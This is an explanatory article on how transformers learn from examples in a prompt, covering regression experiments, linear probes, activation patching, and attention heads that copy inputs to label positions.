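# How transformers learn from examples in a prompt: copying, the division of work between layers, and the evidence from probes

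## In-context learning and the tools for looking inside a transformer

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes a sequence of items, such as the words of a text, and predicts what comes next. Nearly all the language models behind today's chatbots are transformers. Training adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it computes, and the weights stay fixed once training ends. A trained model can still pick up a new task from a few worked examples in its prompt. This ability is called in-context learning, and it became widely known in 2020 through GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI.

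*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) illustrates in-context learning with the prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", which a language model completes with "dog". Nothing in the prompt mentions French or translation. Each complete pair is a demonstration, an input followed by its label. The query is "chien", the input whose label the model must supply.

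In-context learning also works with numbers. Suppose the demonstrations are (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → 3, and the query is (2, 1). If the label is a weighted sum of the two entries, the coefficients must be 2 and 3, and the answer is 7. Another prompt may use different coefficients, and the same network then has to give a different answer without being retrained.

A language model has processed a great deal of French and English in training, so the demonstrations in the French example may only have prompted it to use a skill it already had. Garg and colleagues raise this doubt about language models in general, asking whether they learn new tasks from the prompt or retrieve one of the many tasks they learned in training. Numerical tasks make it easier to tell, because an experimenter can control all of the model's training data.

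### Inside a transformer

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each position in the token sequence has a vector, a long list of numbers that starts out as a representation of the token at that position. Each layer reads the vector and adds its output to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position is an activation.

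A layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). If h is the vector that enters the layer, then the layer computes

h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel. Everything that one layer passes to another goes through it, and it does no processing of its own. The stream is a vector with hundreds of entries in small models and sometimes tens of thousands in large ones, so different layers can write in different directions without overwriting each other. Whatever a layer adds stays there until a later layer removes it.

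Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, each computing three shorter vectors at every position: a query q, a key k and a value v. (An attention query is unrelated to the query that ends a prompt.) To update position i, the head scores every available position j by the match between query and key, qᵢ · kⱼ / √d, where d is the length of these vectors. The softmax function turns the scores into positive fractions aᵢⱼ that add up to one. The head then forms the mixture Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at position i. The head in effect copies from a single position if one key matches far better than the rest, and averages over the sequence if all match about equally. Elhage and colleagues stress that the queries and keys determine where the head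 reads from, separately from the values and output matrix, which determine what it carries over.

The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on neural network internals, describes the usual division of labour: attention routes and gathers information, while MLPs often transform it or retrieve stored facts.

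In the decoder transformers that generate text, a position can read only from itself and from earlier positions. The model learns by predicting each next item, and there would be nothing to predict if a position could read that item. With this restriction, a single run gives a separate prediction at every position, each based only on the items up to that point. The restriction also means that any step that needs an input together with its label has to happen at the label's position or later. In a sequence of inputs and labels x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, for example, the activation at x₂ can depend on the first pair and on x₂, but not on y₂.

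### The regression test bed

Much of the later work on small models starts from an experiment by Garg and colleagues. For every training sequence, they drew a new vector of coefficients w with 20 entries, each from a standard normal distribution, and drew the inputs x₁, x₂ and so on in the same way. The label of each input was yᵢ = w · xᵢ. Inputs and labels alternated in the sequence, and at each input the model had to predict the label from the pairs before it. The training objective was the squared error averaged over all these predictions, so the model was trained to predict after zero demonstrations, one, two and so on. The transformer had 12 layers with 8 heads each and 9.5 million weights, which is tiny compared with language models, and its training data contained no text.

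The appeal of this set-up is that statisticians already know the best possible predictor. Without noise it is least squares, the linear rule that fits the demonstrations with the smallest squared error (and, where several rules fit equally well, the one with the smallest coefficients). With 20 or more demonstrations, least squares recovers w exactly. If the labels contain random noise, the best predictor is ridge regression, which picks the w that minimises

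Σⱼ (w · xⱼ − yⱼ)² + λ‖w‖².

The second term penalizes large coefficients. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023) use the same benchmark in *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, where the right penalty is λ = σ²/τ² when the noise has variance σ² and the coefficients have variance τ². Suppose there is one coefficient, w, and the prompt contains the single demonstration 1 → 3. Least squares sets w = 3. With λ = 0.5, ridge regression sets w = 3/1.5 = 2, because noise probably accounts for part of the label. For a query of 2, least squares predicts 6 and ridge regression predicts 4. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that a model that does this has to compute a new linear rule inside its activations from the data in each prompt, rather than apply one fixed rule.

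Garg and colleagues found that their transformer comes close to the optimum. They scaled the error so that always answering zero has an error of 1. The transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 demonstrations, where least squares makes no error, and 0.0006 with 40. Simpler methods, such as averaging the labels of the nearest inputs, did far worse.

The model cannot be answering with a coefficient vector memorised in training. It met about 32 million of them, and Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best match would leave an error of about 0.2. The same holds for a second model trained on only 10,000 distinct vectors, which reached a similar accuracy although its best match would leave an error of about 0.5. But some of the other tests suggest that the model has not learned least squares in the textbook sense. When the researchers tripled the size of the inputs, the model's error with 40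 demonstrations rose to 0.58, while least squares would still have been exact. The learned procedure generalises across rules, but it is tuned to the kind of inputs used in training.

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) took the comparison further and found that trained transformers closely match gradient descent, ridge regression or exact least squares, depending on the depth of the model and the noise in the data. But predictions alone may not reveal which algorithm a model uses, because gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps, can reach the same answer as solving the equations directly. To tell them apart, researchers have to examine the model's activations.

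### Probes, patching and ablation

A linear probe is a linear model that researchers fit to a network's activations to predict a chosen quantity. The term comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). The researcher keeps the network frozen, runs it on many prompts, saves the activation h at one layer and position each time, fits the formula Wh + b to the quantity, and checks the fit on fresh prompts. For example, a probe on the activation at y₂ might try to predict x₂, to find out whether the input has reached the position of its label. A good score shows that a linear formula can recover the quantity from that activation, but a bad score is more ambiguous because the information may be there in a nonlinear form. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* reports this for the coefficients w in the late layers of its regression models.

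Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the method with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves an activation, then runs the Colosseum prompt with the saved activation substituted in, and checks whether the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this over layers and positions shows which activations cause the difference between the two outputs.

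Such a map depends on the pair of prompts. Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, whereas patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds the parts that deal with the language of the sentence. The direction of patching also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish inserting a clean activation into a corrupted run, which tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour, from inserting a corrupted activation into a clean run, which tests whether the behaviour needs the original activation. The two tests can disagree when an answer involves more than one component. If it requires two components together, restoring only one achieves nothing, but corrupting either one breaks the answer. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting only one does not break it.

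Ablation tests whether a behaviour depends on a component by replacing the component's output with zero or with its average over many inputs. For example, one could replace a single attention head's output with its average and measure how much the regression error rises. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled than zero, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. They generally prefer patching to either kind of ablation, because ablation removes everything a component carries, not just the information under study.

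Both kinds of intervention can understate a component's role. When researchers disable certain heads in language models, other heads that normally contribute little take over part of the work; Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the replacements compensated for about 70% of the loss. Changing one place at a time can also miss effects that appear only when two places change together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much is missed for an idealised class of cubic interactions between sites. With the simplest kind of connection, patching single sites cannot detect 30.0% of the dimensions of that class when there are two sites, and 71.4% when there are five. These figures don't measure how much real models rely on such interactions, but a null result from a single patch is weak evidence that a component plays no role.

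Information is present in an activation if a probe can recover it, and the model uses that information if changing it changes the model's behavior. Because a probe can recover information that later layers don't use, Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to generate hypotheses and interventions to test them.

### What the weights store and what the prompt supplies

A model can label an input correctly by using the demonstrations in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning, or by using what it stored in its weights during training, which they call in-weights learning. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) devised two tests to separate these in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They trained transformers on images of handwritten characters, with a fixed label for each kind of character. Each sequence had eight image-label pairs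 followed by a query image.

The test for in-context learning used two kinds of character that were absent from training, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned to them at random in each sequence. Stored knowledge doesn't help here, and guessing is right half the time. The test for in-weights learning used familiar characters with their usual labels but left the query's character out of the demonstrations, so the prompt doesn't contain the answer. Guessing is then right about once in 1,600 tries.

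Which ability a model acquired depended on the training data. In-context learning grew stronger, and in-weights learning weaker, when the same characters recurred within a sequence and when there were many different characters, each of them rare. In most of the experiments, no model was good at both. But when Chan and colleagues made some characters much more common than others, roughly as words are in natural languages, one model could keep both abilities, with the common characters stored in its weights. In some runs, in-context learning appeared early and then faded with further training. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) analyse this pattern in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, using a simplified model that selects between a stored predictor and one based on the prompt.

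The distinction is less sharp than the two tests suggest, because a model may also use the prompt to work out which stored answer to give. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a set of Markov chains, random processes in which the current state sets the odds of the next one. When the set was small, the model stored the odds for every chain in its weights and used the sequence to identify the chain. When the set was large, it estimated the odds from the sequence itself, with the help of an induction head, an attention head that finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads what followed them. For sets of intermediate size, the model first estimated the odds, then switched to identifying the chain with more training. Both procedures adapt to the prompt without changing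 the weights, and both can predict well on familiar chains, but only estimation works on a chain that was not in the training set. The French example has the same ambiguity, and nobody has a clean list of what was in the training set in that case.

Other experiments are designed so that the model can store part of the solution in its weights but has to infer the rest from the prompt. In *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026), all sequences share one table of transition probabilities, which the model can store. How strongly each past token counts varies from sequence to sequence, so the model has to infer that from the prompt. Guo and colleagues use a similar design for regression. Their labels follow yᵢ = w · Φ(xᵢ) plus noise, where the representation function Φ is a possibly complicated transformation of the input. Φ is the same in every sequence,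 while w is new each time. The best possible predictor for this task computes Φ(x) for every input and then runs ridge regression on the results, so a transformer that performs well has to combine a transformation stored in its weights with coefficients learned from the prompt.

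## How the lower layers transform the inputs

In the regression task of Guo and colleagues, where y = w · Φ(x) plus noise, fitting a linear rule to the raw inputs gives wrong answers, as a one-dimensional example shows. Let Φ(x) = x² and w = 2, with no noise. The demonstrations are (1, 2) and (2, 8), and the query is 3. Least squares on the raw inputs gives

w = (1 × 2 + 2 × 8) / (1² + 2²) = 3.6,

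so it predicts 3.6 × 3 = 10.8. Squaring the inputs first turns the demonstrations into (1, 2) and (4, 8), and least squares then gives

w = (1 × 2 + 4 × 8) / (1² + 4²) = 2,

which leads to 2 × 3² = 18, the right answer. Adding an intercept to the first method doesn't help, because the straight line through both demonstrations predicts 14.

Guo and colleagues used a harder Φ, an MLP with one to four layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a random matrix and then divides every negative entry by 100. They rescaled the final output to length one. The inputs had d = 20 entries, Φ(x) had D = 5, 20 or 80 entries, and each sequence contained 41 pairs.

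### What a transformer could compute

Guo and colleagues construct the weights of a transformer that solves this task (Theorem 1). In part (a), they show that the first L + 2 layers are enough to compute an L-layer Φ at every input token and copy each result to the label token that follows. The layers above then approximate ridge regression on the transformed pairs, with more layers needed for a closer approximation. The construction needs five heads and a width of 2D + d + 10, which is 70 when d and D are both 20. It replaces the softmax in attention with a simpler function and leaves out the rescaling of Φ(x). The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may find different ones.

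Any solution needs a nonlinear step somewhere. In *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning*, Sun, Jadbabaie and Azizan (2025) studied linear attention, which omits the softmax. They proved that with Gaussian inputs and a nonlinear target, no stack of linear-attention layers, however deep, has a lower expected error than the best linear predictor. For quadratic functions, adding one feed-forward layer below the attention layer removes this limit. This layer multiplies two linear functions of the input, so it can compute x × x directly. The labels are linear in these products, so attention can fit them.

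The nonlinear step can also be in an attention layer instead of a feed-forward layer. In *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2026) construct a transformer whose early attention layers include a nonlinearity. These layers compute the powers 1, x, x² and so on for every input, and a final linear attention layer approximates least squares on them. Like Theorem 1, this construction shows only what some set of weights can do, so finding out what a trained model does requires measuring its activations.

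### Where probes find the transformed input

Guo and colleagues trained a transformer with 12 layers, 8 heads and a width of 256 for each setting of Φ and the noise. Training took 300,000 steps with 64 new sequences per step, about 19 million sequences in all. The trained models' error was close to that of ridge regression on the true Φ(x). The noise and the size of Φ(x) affected this error more than the depth of Φ did.

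To locate Φ(x), they fitted a separate linear probe at every layer. Each probe predicted Φ(xᵢ) from the activation at the input token xᵢ, with one formula for all 41 positions. They ran the model on 2,560 sequences and held back 256 of them to measure the error. As a baseline, they also fitted a probe to the raw input. The baseline is important because a linear formula in x already captures part of this kind of MLP, whose output remains correlated with its input. (In the squaring example it would capture nothing: if positive and negative inputs are equally likely, no linear formula in x predicts x² better than a constant does.)

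The probe error for Φ(x) fell through the lower layers and rose again through the upper ones, but the probe error for the ridge regression prediction fell steadily through all the layers. The error for Φ(x) was lowest at layer 1, 3, 4 or 5, depending on the model. The minimum came at a higher layer when Φ was deeper, at layer 4 for a three-layer Φ and layer 5 for a four-layer Φ.

The model has one MLP per layer, so if it builds Φ step by step, it should need roughly one layer for each layer of Φ. The shift with depth is consistent with this. But these probes tested only for the final Φ(x), so they don't show whether the model computes the same intermediate steps as the original MLP.

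The division was clearest in a model with a four-layer Φ and little noise. It computed Φ(x) by layer 5, had copied it to the label tokens by layer 6, and began improving its prediction at layer 7. In Theorem 1, preparation also ends at layer 6 (L + 2, with L = 4). Guo and colleagues describe the separation as strong in certain runs, so it may be less clear in others. They also found that the upper layers of one model could learn linear rules when given new problems directly, which is better evidence for a division of work than the probe curves alone.

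The division appeared early in training. In a separate run with a two-layer Φ and D = 10, the probes could not recover Φ(x) from any layer at 2,000 steps. By 5,000 steps the lower and upper layers had begun to differ, and at 10,000 steps the curve had the same shape with smaller errors. If other runs follow the same course, the division emerges in about the first 2% of the 300,000 training steps, and the rest of training refines it.

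### Why a rising error does not prove that information is gone

The model may not need Φ(x) after it makes a prediction. At an input token it only has to output the predicted label, and the training objective doesn't reward keeping the vector used to predict it. Overwriting Φ(x) would also free some of the 256 dimensions for other uses.

The rising error is consistent with this, but there is another possibility. Layers only add to the residual stream, so the same probe would keep working if the upper layers wrote only in directions that don't affect its output. A rising error therefore means that they changed the part of the activation the probe used. They may have erased Φ(x) or converted it to a nonlinear form.

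Suppose that in the squaring example an upper layer replaces Φ(3) = 9 with the product 2 × 9 = 18. In another prompt, the coefficient is 5 and the product is 45. A linear probe uses one formula for all prompts, and no linear formula recovers Φ(x) from such products when the coefficient varies, so the probe's error rises. But if the activation also contains the coefficient, the information is still there, because dividing the product by the coefficient gives exactly 9.

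Guo and colleagues also compared the first four positions with the rest. The lower layers computed Φ(x) about equally well in both groups, as one would expect of a step that doesn't depend on the demonstrations. In the upper layers, the probe error rose more at the first four positions, so what happens to Φ(x) there seems to depend on how many demonstrations the model has already processed. This connects the rise in error to the learning step, but it doesn't show whether the upper layers erase Φ(x) or convert it.

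Work on a different kind of model makes conversion plausible. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) examines TabPFN, a transformer that takes a table of labelled rows as its prompt and predicts the labels of new rows. On tables generated from simple arithmetic expressions, the content of the solution appeared early, and the later layers mainly converted it into the form the output stage needs. The study used probes and read predictions out of intermediate layers, but left patching and ablation to future work.

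Large pretrained models also have intermediate layers that are easier to read than the last one. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) found that probing the final layer, the usual practice, is often a poor choice. For language models, they recommend a fixed location 60% of the way up, which on average gave 86% of the improvement from searching all layers and components. Their results resemble the regression curves only in shape, because these probes measure how useful an activation is for a classification task and don't track a known quantity such as Φ(x).

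### Preparation that depends on the labels

Computing Φ(x) requires only the input, but in some other tasks the early layers have to use the labels in the prompt to prepare the inputs. In sparse linear regression, for example, most coefficients are zero, and the inputs alone don't show which ones.

In *How Transformers Utilize Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Learning?*, Chen, Zhao and Zou (2024) trained transformers on inputs with 16 entries, of which at most four affected the label. They switched off one attention head at a time. In the first layer no head stood out, while in each later layer one head mattered more than the others. They then kept all the heads in the first layer but only the most important one in each later layer, and trained this reduced model further. At every layer, probes for the prediction gave almost the same results as in the original model.

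From this they proposed a procedure that they call "preprocess-then-optimize". The first layer multiplies each entry of the input by an estimate of its relevance, and the later layers run gradient descent on the result. The estimate for entry j is its average product with the label over the n demonstrations:

r̂ⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢⱼ yᵢ.

Suppose only the first of two entries matters and its coefficient is 2. The demonstrations (1, 1) → 2 and (1, −1) → 2 give r̂₁ = (2 + 2)/2 = 2 and r̂₂ = (2 − 2)/2 = 0. Multiplying each entry by its estimate doubles the first and removes the second. With more entries and some noise, the irrelevant entries would shrink, but not to zero.

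Chen and colleagues proved that this preparation can reduce the error due to noise. With enough demonstrations, and ignoring logarithmic factors, that error shrinks in proportion to s/n, where s is the number of relevant entries. For ordinary least squares and ridge regression, it shrinks only in proportion to d/n, where d is the total number of entries.

To check whether trained models do something similar, the researchers took the first layer's output for a set of unlabelled queries and ran ordinary gradient descent on it, using the true labels. The error was lower with outputs from models with four or eight heads than with outputs from a one-head model. So the first layer of a multi-head model makes the inputs easier to learn from. The test doesn't establish that the layer uses this particular formula, and the theoretical analysis leaves out the MLPs.

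*Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives more direct evidence from a related task. The researchers divided 16 input entries into four fixed groups and let only one group affect the labels in each prompt. In their 12-layer transformer, activations from prompts with different relevant groups separated clearly only from layer 5 on. When the researchers replaced the layer-5 activation with the average activation for one of the groups, the error fell if that group was the relevant one and rose sharply if it was not. The later layers therefore use the information about which entries matter.

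The two experiments differ on the depth at which the model identifies relevant entries, and the layout of the prompt may explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues put each input and its label at the same position, so the first attention layer can multiply them. Han and colleagues read their activations from separate label tokens. Guo and colleagues argue that with separate tokens, a single attention layer is unlikely to compute such products, because each position at first holds either the input or the label and the model has to bring the two together before multiplying them.

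The Markov-chain models of Gibson and colleagues also start by bringing items together. When these models estimate transition probabilities from the sequence, the first attention layer adds the previous state to each position, forming the pairs that the induction head in the second layer uses. Gibson and colleagues traced this by ablating one connection at a time. Early in training, the same models use a simpler strategy and predict from how often each state has occurred. At that stage, the first attention layer averages over the whole sequence and the MLP above it turns the result directly into a prediction, so there is no separate preparation stage.

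A language model can also transform the query before it produces the answer. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) tests Gemma-2-27B on prompts that pair a city with the capital of its country without naming the country. The researchers patched two attention heads in layer 24 with activations from prompts that paired universities with telephone codes. The capital of the university's country then rose into the top ten answers at least 73% of the time, usually from a rank in the hundreds or thousands. These heads evidently represent the country in a form that doesn't depend on the question, and deeper heads turn it into a capital. The country plays a similar role to Φ(x), but the model has to infer from the demonstrations that it needs the country.

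### When preparation and learning overlap

A model with enough layers can start fitting before it has finished preparing the inputs. An input with d entries has (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 quadratic features, counting the constant and the entries themselves, so an input with four entries has 15. Sun and colleagues proved that a single block, consisting of a feed-forward layer and an attention layer, must make large errors if it is too narrow to hold all of them. A deeper model can avoid this by computing some of the features in one block, adjusting their coefficients, and moving on to other features in the next. Sun and colleagues trained models with room for only 12 features on the four-entry task, and the deeper ones learned it well. A model that worked this way would alternate between building features and fitting them from the first block to the last. The low errors are consistent with this scheme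 but don't show which features each layer of the trained models computes.

Some models for tables are designed to transform the inputs and learn from the examples in separate stages. TabICL, for instance, first builds a vector for each row and only then learns from the labelled rows. *When Does Depth Help?* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studies the 24 layers that TabPFN-3 devotes to in-context learning, using a separate classifier fitted to the output of each layer on 72 datasets. Accuracy was already 82.2% at layer 2 and reached only 85.6% at layer 23. Most of the information the model needs for its prediction is therefore available in the early layers of this stack, although later layers still help, especially with ambiguous cases. Repeating one layer instead of using different ones, or changing the order of the layers, made the predictions worse on average.

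Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, explain when a model benefits from using early results to guide later layers. In their theory, each layer gathers a limited amount of information about the coefficients w from the demonstrations, and what a later layer gathers can depend on what earlier layers found. This flexibility doesn't help if the coefficients have a Gaussian distribution, because the remaining uncertainty depends on which quantities the model has measured and not on their values. A single layer with the same total capacity can therefore gather all the information at once.

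The result changes if the possible coefficient vectors form a tree. A tree of depth four has 15 coordinates, but each task uses only the four on one path from the root. Each measurement helps determine the branch and therefore which coordinate to measure next. Trained models followed this strategy. Raj and Reddy patched the intermediate summary of the task and found that it controlled which information later attention layers collected.

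Guo and colleagues drew the coefficients w from a Gaussian and used the same Φ in every sequence, so the model should compute the same features whatever it learns about w. This favours a clean division between lower and upper layers. A model may divide the work less cleanly when the useful features depend on the task in the prompt.

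## Copying in transformers trained on regression

Computing Φ(x) at the input tokens isn't enough to learn from the demonstrations, because each label sits at a different position from its input. Gradient descent shows why this is a problem. Starting from w = 0, the first step gives

w = η Σⱼ yⱼxⱼ,

where η is the step size and each term multiplies a label by its own input. (In a task with a representation function, Φ(xⱼ) takes the place of xⱼ.)

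When the demonstrations are again (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → 3, the query is (2, 1) and η = 1, the step gives w = 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (2, 3) and the correct prediction, 7. If the two labels are swapped, w becomes (3, 2) and the prediction becomes 8. A procedure that added up the inputs and the labels separately would get (1, 1) and 5 in both cases, so its prediction would be the same for both prompts.

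This is why Guo and colleagues doubt that a single attention layer can learn from separate input and label tokens. Their argument is heuristic, but when they trained a one-layer transformer on ordinary linear regression in this format, its error was 1.01, about the same as always answering zero.

The model must first combine each input with its label, and in a decoder the label token is the earliest position where it can do so.

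### A head that copies from a fixed distance

Guo and colleagues show how a single attention head can do this. The head has to find the right position by its number, since the inputs are random and their content gives no clue. For this purpose the vector at position i includes the numbers 1, i, i² and i³. To copy from m positions back, the head uses the query and key

qᵢ = (i³, i², i),

kⱼ = (−1, 2j + 2m, 1 − m² − 2mj − j²).

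Every entry is a linear combination of the position numbers, so ordinary query and key matrices can produce it. Multiplying out gives the score

qᵢ · kⱼ = i × (1 − (i − j − m)²).

The score is i at the wanted position, j = i − m, zero one place to either side, and negative everywhere else. The construction replaces the softmax with a function that sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by i, so the weight is exactly 1 at the wanted position and 0 at all others.

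For example, the label y₂ is at position 4, and its input x₂ is one place before it, so m = 1. The query is (64, 16, 4), and the head computes:

| Position | Token | Key | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ | (−1, 4, −3) | −12 | 0 |
| 2 | y₁ | (−1, 6, −8) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | x₂ | (−1, 8, −15) | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | y₂ | (−1, 10, −24) | 0 | 0 |

The value matrix passes on the content of input tokens but not label tokens, so input tokens receive nothing from the labels before them. The residual stream at position 4, which started with zeros where an input would go, now contains both x₂ and y₂.

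Theorem 1 places one such head in layer L + 2, after the layers that compute Φ(x). Trained models use the softmax, which never gives a weight of exactly zero, but the difference is small. With the scores in the table, a softmax would put about 96% of the weight on x₂, and this share grows at later positions because the highest score, i, increases with position.

### Probes at the label tokens

To look for this copying step in trained models, Guo and colleagues fitted probes that predict Φ(xᵢ) from the activation at the label token yᵢ. The probe error was lowest at layer 5 or 6. This minimum came at a later layer than the minimum at the input tokens and was higher, so the copy appears to lose some information.

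Probes are more informative here than usual because a label token starts with only one number, yᵢ, which contains very little information about the 20 entries of xᵢ. Anything more that a probe recovers about xᵢ at that position must have come through attention.

But it's less clear what the attention heads copied. They may have copied Φ(xᵢ), as in Theorem 1. Or they may have copied the raw xᵢ a layer late, and the MLPs, which apply the same weights at every position, then computed Φ at both tokens in parallel. Either would produce such a delay. A probe for the raw input at the label tokens could help distinguish these possibilities, but the probes Guo and colleagues report for this task track only Φ(x) and the ridge regression prediction. The probes also don't show that later layers use the copy.

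### Sequences in which every item is both input and label

A second task reveals more about what the model copies. In this task, which Guo and colleagues call a dynamical system, each state depends on the k states before it:

xᵢ₊₁ = WᵀΦ(xᵢ₋ₖ₊₁, …, xᵢ) + noise.

As before, only the coefficients, here a matrix W, change between sequences. Each state serves as the label for the states before it and as part of the input for the next one, so there are no separate labels.

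Suppose that k = 2, each state is a single number, Φ(a, b) = a × b and W = 2, with no noise. A sequence that starts with 1 and 3 continues with 2 × 1 × 3 = 6, and the next state is 2 × 3 × 6 = 36. To predict 36 at position 3, where it starts with only the 6, the model needs two things from earlier positions:

- It needs the previous state, 3, to compute Φ(3, 6) = 18.
- It needs Φ(1, 3) = 3, which it computed at position 2, because 6 is the label that belongs to this value. Dividing 6 by 3 gives W = 2, and 2 × 18 = 36.

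Theorem 2 of the same paper constructs a transformer that works this way. Its first attention layer copies the k − 1 earlier states to the current position, with a separate head for each distance. The next layers compute Φ, and one more head copies the result one position forward, next to its label. The model has to assemble each pair only once, and later positions can read all the finished pairs through attention.

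Guo and colleagues then probed a trained model with k = 3 and a two-layer Φ with 80 outputs. Copying a state may be hard to tell apart from the matrix multiplication that follows it, so their probes predicted each earlier state after multiplication by its part of Φ's first weight matrix. The state one step back could be predicted in this form at layer 3, and the state two steps back at layer 4, slightly less accurately. By layer 4 the model also seemed to have computed Φ except for the final rescaling to length one, and the probe error for the rescaled version kept falling until layer 6.

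Probes also detected the second copy. At position i, they recovered the representation from position i − 1, but not those from two or more positions back. Because the states in a sequence are related, a probe might partly predict an earlier representation even if the model had copied nothing, but the failure on older representations makes that explanation less likely. Recomputing the previous representation at position i would also be harder than in the first task, because with k = 3 that representation depends on the state three steps back, which position i doesn't need for its own Φ.

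The order of layers 3 and 4 may be an accident of one training run. In a second model, where Φ had 20 outputs, all the earlier states and the intermediate steps of Φ were clearest after layer 4. The construction also copies the earlier states in a single layer.

Related evidence comes from systems in which each observation reveals only part of the state, so a model has to combine several. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) reports probe results consistent with tokens that combine the past five observations. As the sequence grew longer, the error of a seven-layer transformer also fell much as the error of seven steps of the proposed learning algorithm would on such tokens. These results support the idea that the model gathers earlier observations before it learns from them, but they don't identify which heads do the gathering. Some theoretical work assumes this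 gathering has already happened. *How do Transformers perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?* (2024) starts with tokens that already contain the current and previous states, on the grounds that a softmax layer with two heads could produce them.

### A first layer that merges inputs and labels

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) relies on the same assumption. It proves that one linear attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent if each token contains both an input and its label. It also shows that a single attention head can build such tokens from separate input and label tokens. Each position is encoded as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the query matrix shifts the 1 by one place so that the vector matches the key of the next position.

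Here the input token receives the label that follows it, so the copy runs in the opposite direction from the one in Guo and colleagues. This is possible because the model, unlike the decoders that generate text, can read later positions.

To test whether training produces a copying layer, von Oswald and colleagues trained a model with two attention layers and no MLPs on separate input and label tokens. During training, they used partial derivatives to measure how strongly the first layer's output at each position depended on each token. At some point, the output became highly sensitive to the next token while staying independent of the others. The model's error dropped to the level of gradient descent only after this change. It matched one step of gradient descent rather than two, as expected if the first layer copies and only the second learns.

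The derivatives measure how a small change in a token affects the first layer's output, so they show directly that information moves from the next token. They don't show whether the second layer depends on this information, although the timing and the final error suggest that it does. The researchers call these findings preliminary.

The model that had to learn to copy took about ten times as long to train as one that received inputs and labels already joined. Its training failed when both layers used linear attention and succeeded only with a softmax in the first layer. The proposition also covers linear attention, so suitable weights existed, but training did not find them.

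*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the theory to linear transformers with L layers. It proves that at certain critical points of the training objective, where the gradient is zero, the first layer joins each input with its label and the other L − 1 layers perform a variant of gradient descent. This is a stronger result than a hand-built construction because training can stop at a critical point, but the theorem doesn't show that training reaches any of these particular points.

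### Copier, selector and classifier

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) proved in *Unveiling Induction Heads* that training on Markov chains can produce a copying layer. In the chains they studied, the next state depends on several earlier states, called its parents. Suppose the parents are the two preceding states and the sequence is C A B C B A B A A B. The final pair, A B, occurred twice before, followed once by C and once by A, so a sensible prediction gives C and A a probability of one half each.

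The trained model reaches this answer with three components. The first attention layer is a "copier", in which each head copies the state from a fixed number of steps earlier to the current position. A feed-forward layer, the "selector", builds a feature from only the informative copied states. The second attention layer, the "classifier", compares the feature at the end of the sequence with the features at earlier positions and averages the states at the matching positions.

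When the selector matches on more states, the prediction is more specific, but longer matches are rarer, so there are fewer examples to average. Chen, Sheen and colleagues derive the criterion that training optimises, which rewards information about the next state and penalises combinations that seldom recur. The model may therefore leave out a true parent that adds little information.

This model needs only one copying step, whereas the dynamical-system model needs two. It predicts at an extra blank position at the end, and the feature at each position describes only the states before it. Each position therefore already holds an input (its parents) and the matching label (its own state). In the models of Guo and colleagues, the representation at position i includes xᵢ itself and belongs with the label xᵢ₊₁, so the model has to copy it forward.

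The proof concerns a simplified transformer trained one component at a time: first the selector, then the copier, and finally a single number that sets how sharply the classifier favours matches. It also assumes each head starts biased towards a different distance, so the division of distances between the heads is partly built in.

Simulations with three possible states, sequences of length 100 and parents one and two steps back agreed with the proof when the researchers kept the three training stages. Two heads learned to copy the two parents, and a third barely changed. When the researchers trained all the weights at once, the selector first gave more weight to the wrong pair of states, those two and three steps back, and the correct pair later reached a weight of only about 0.6. In this run the first layer could also compare the content of the states, but the weights for doing so ended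 up close to zero, so the heads copied by position alone, as in the construction of Guo and colleagues.

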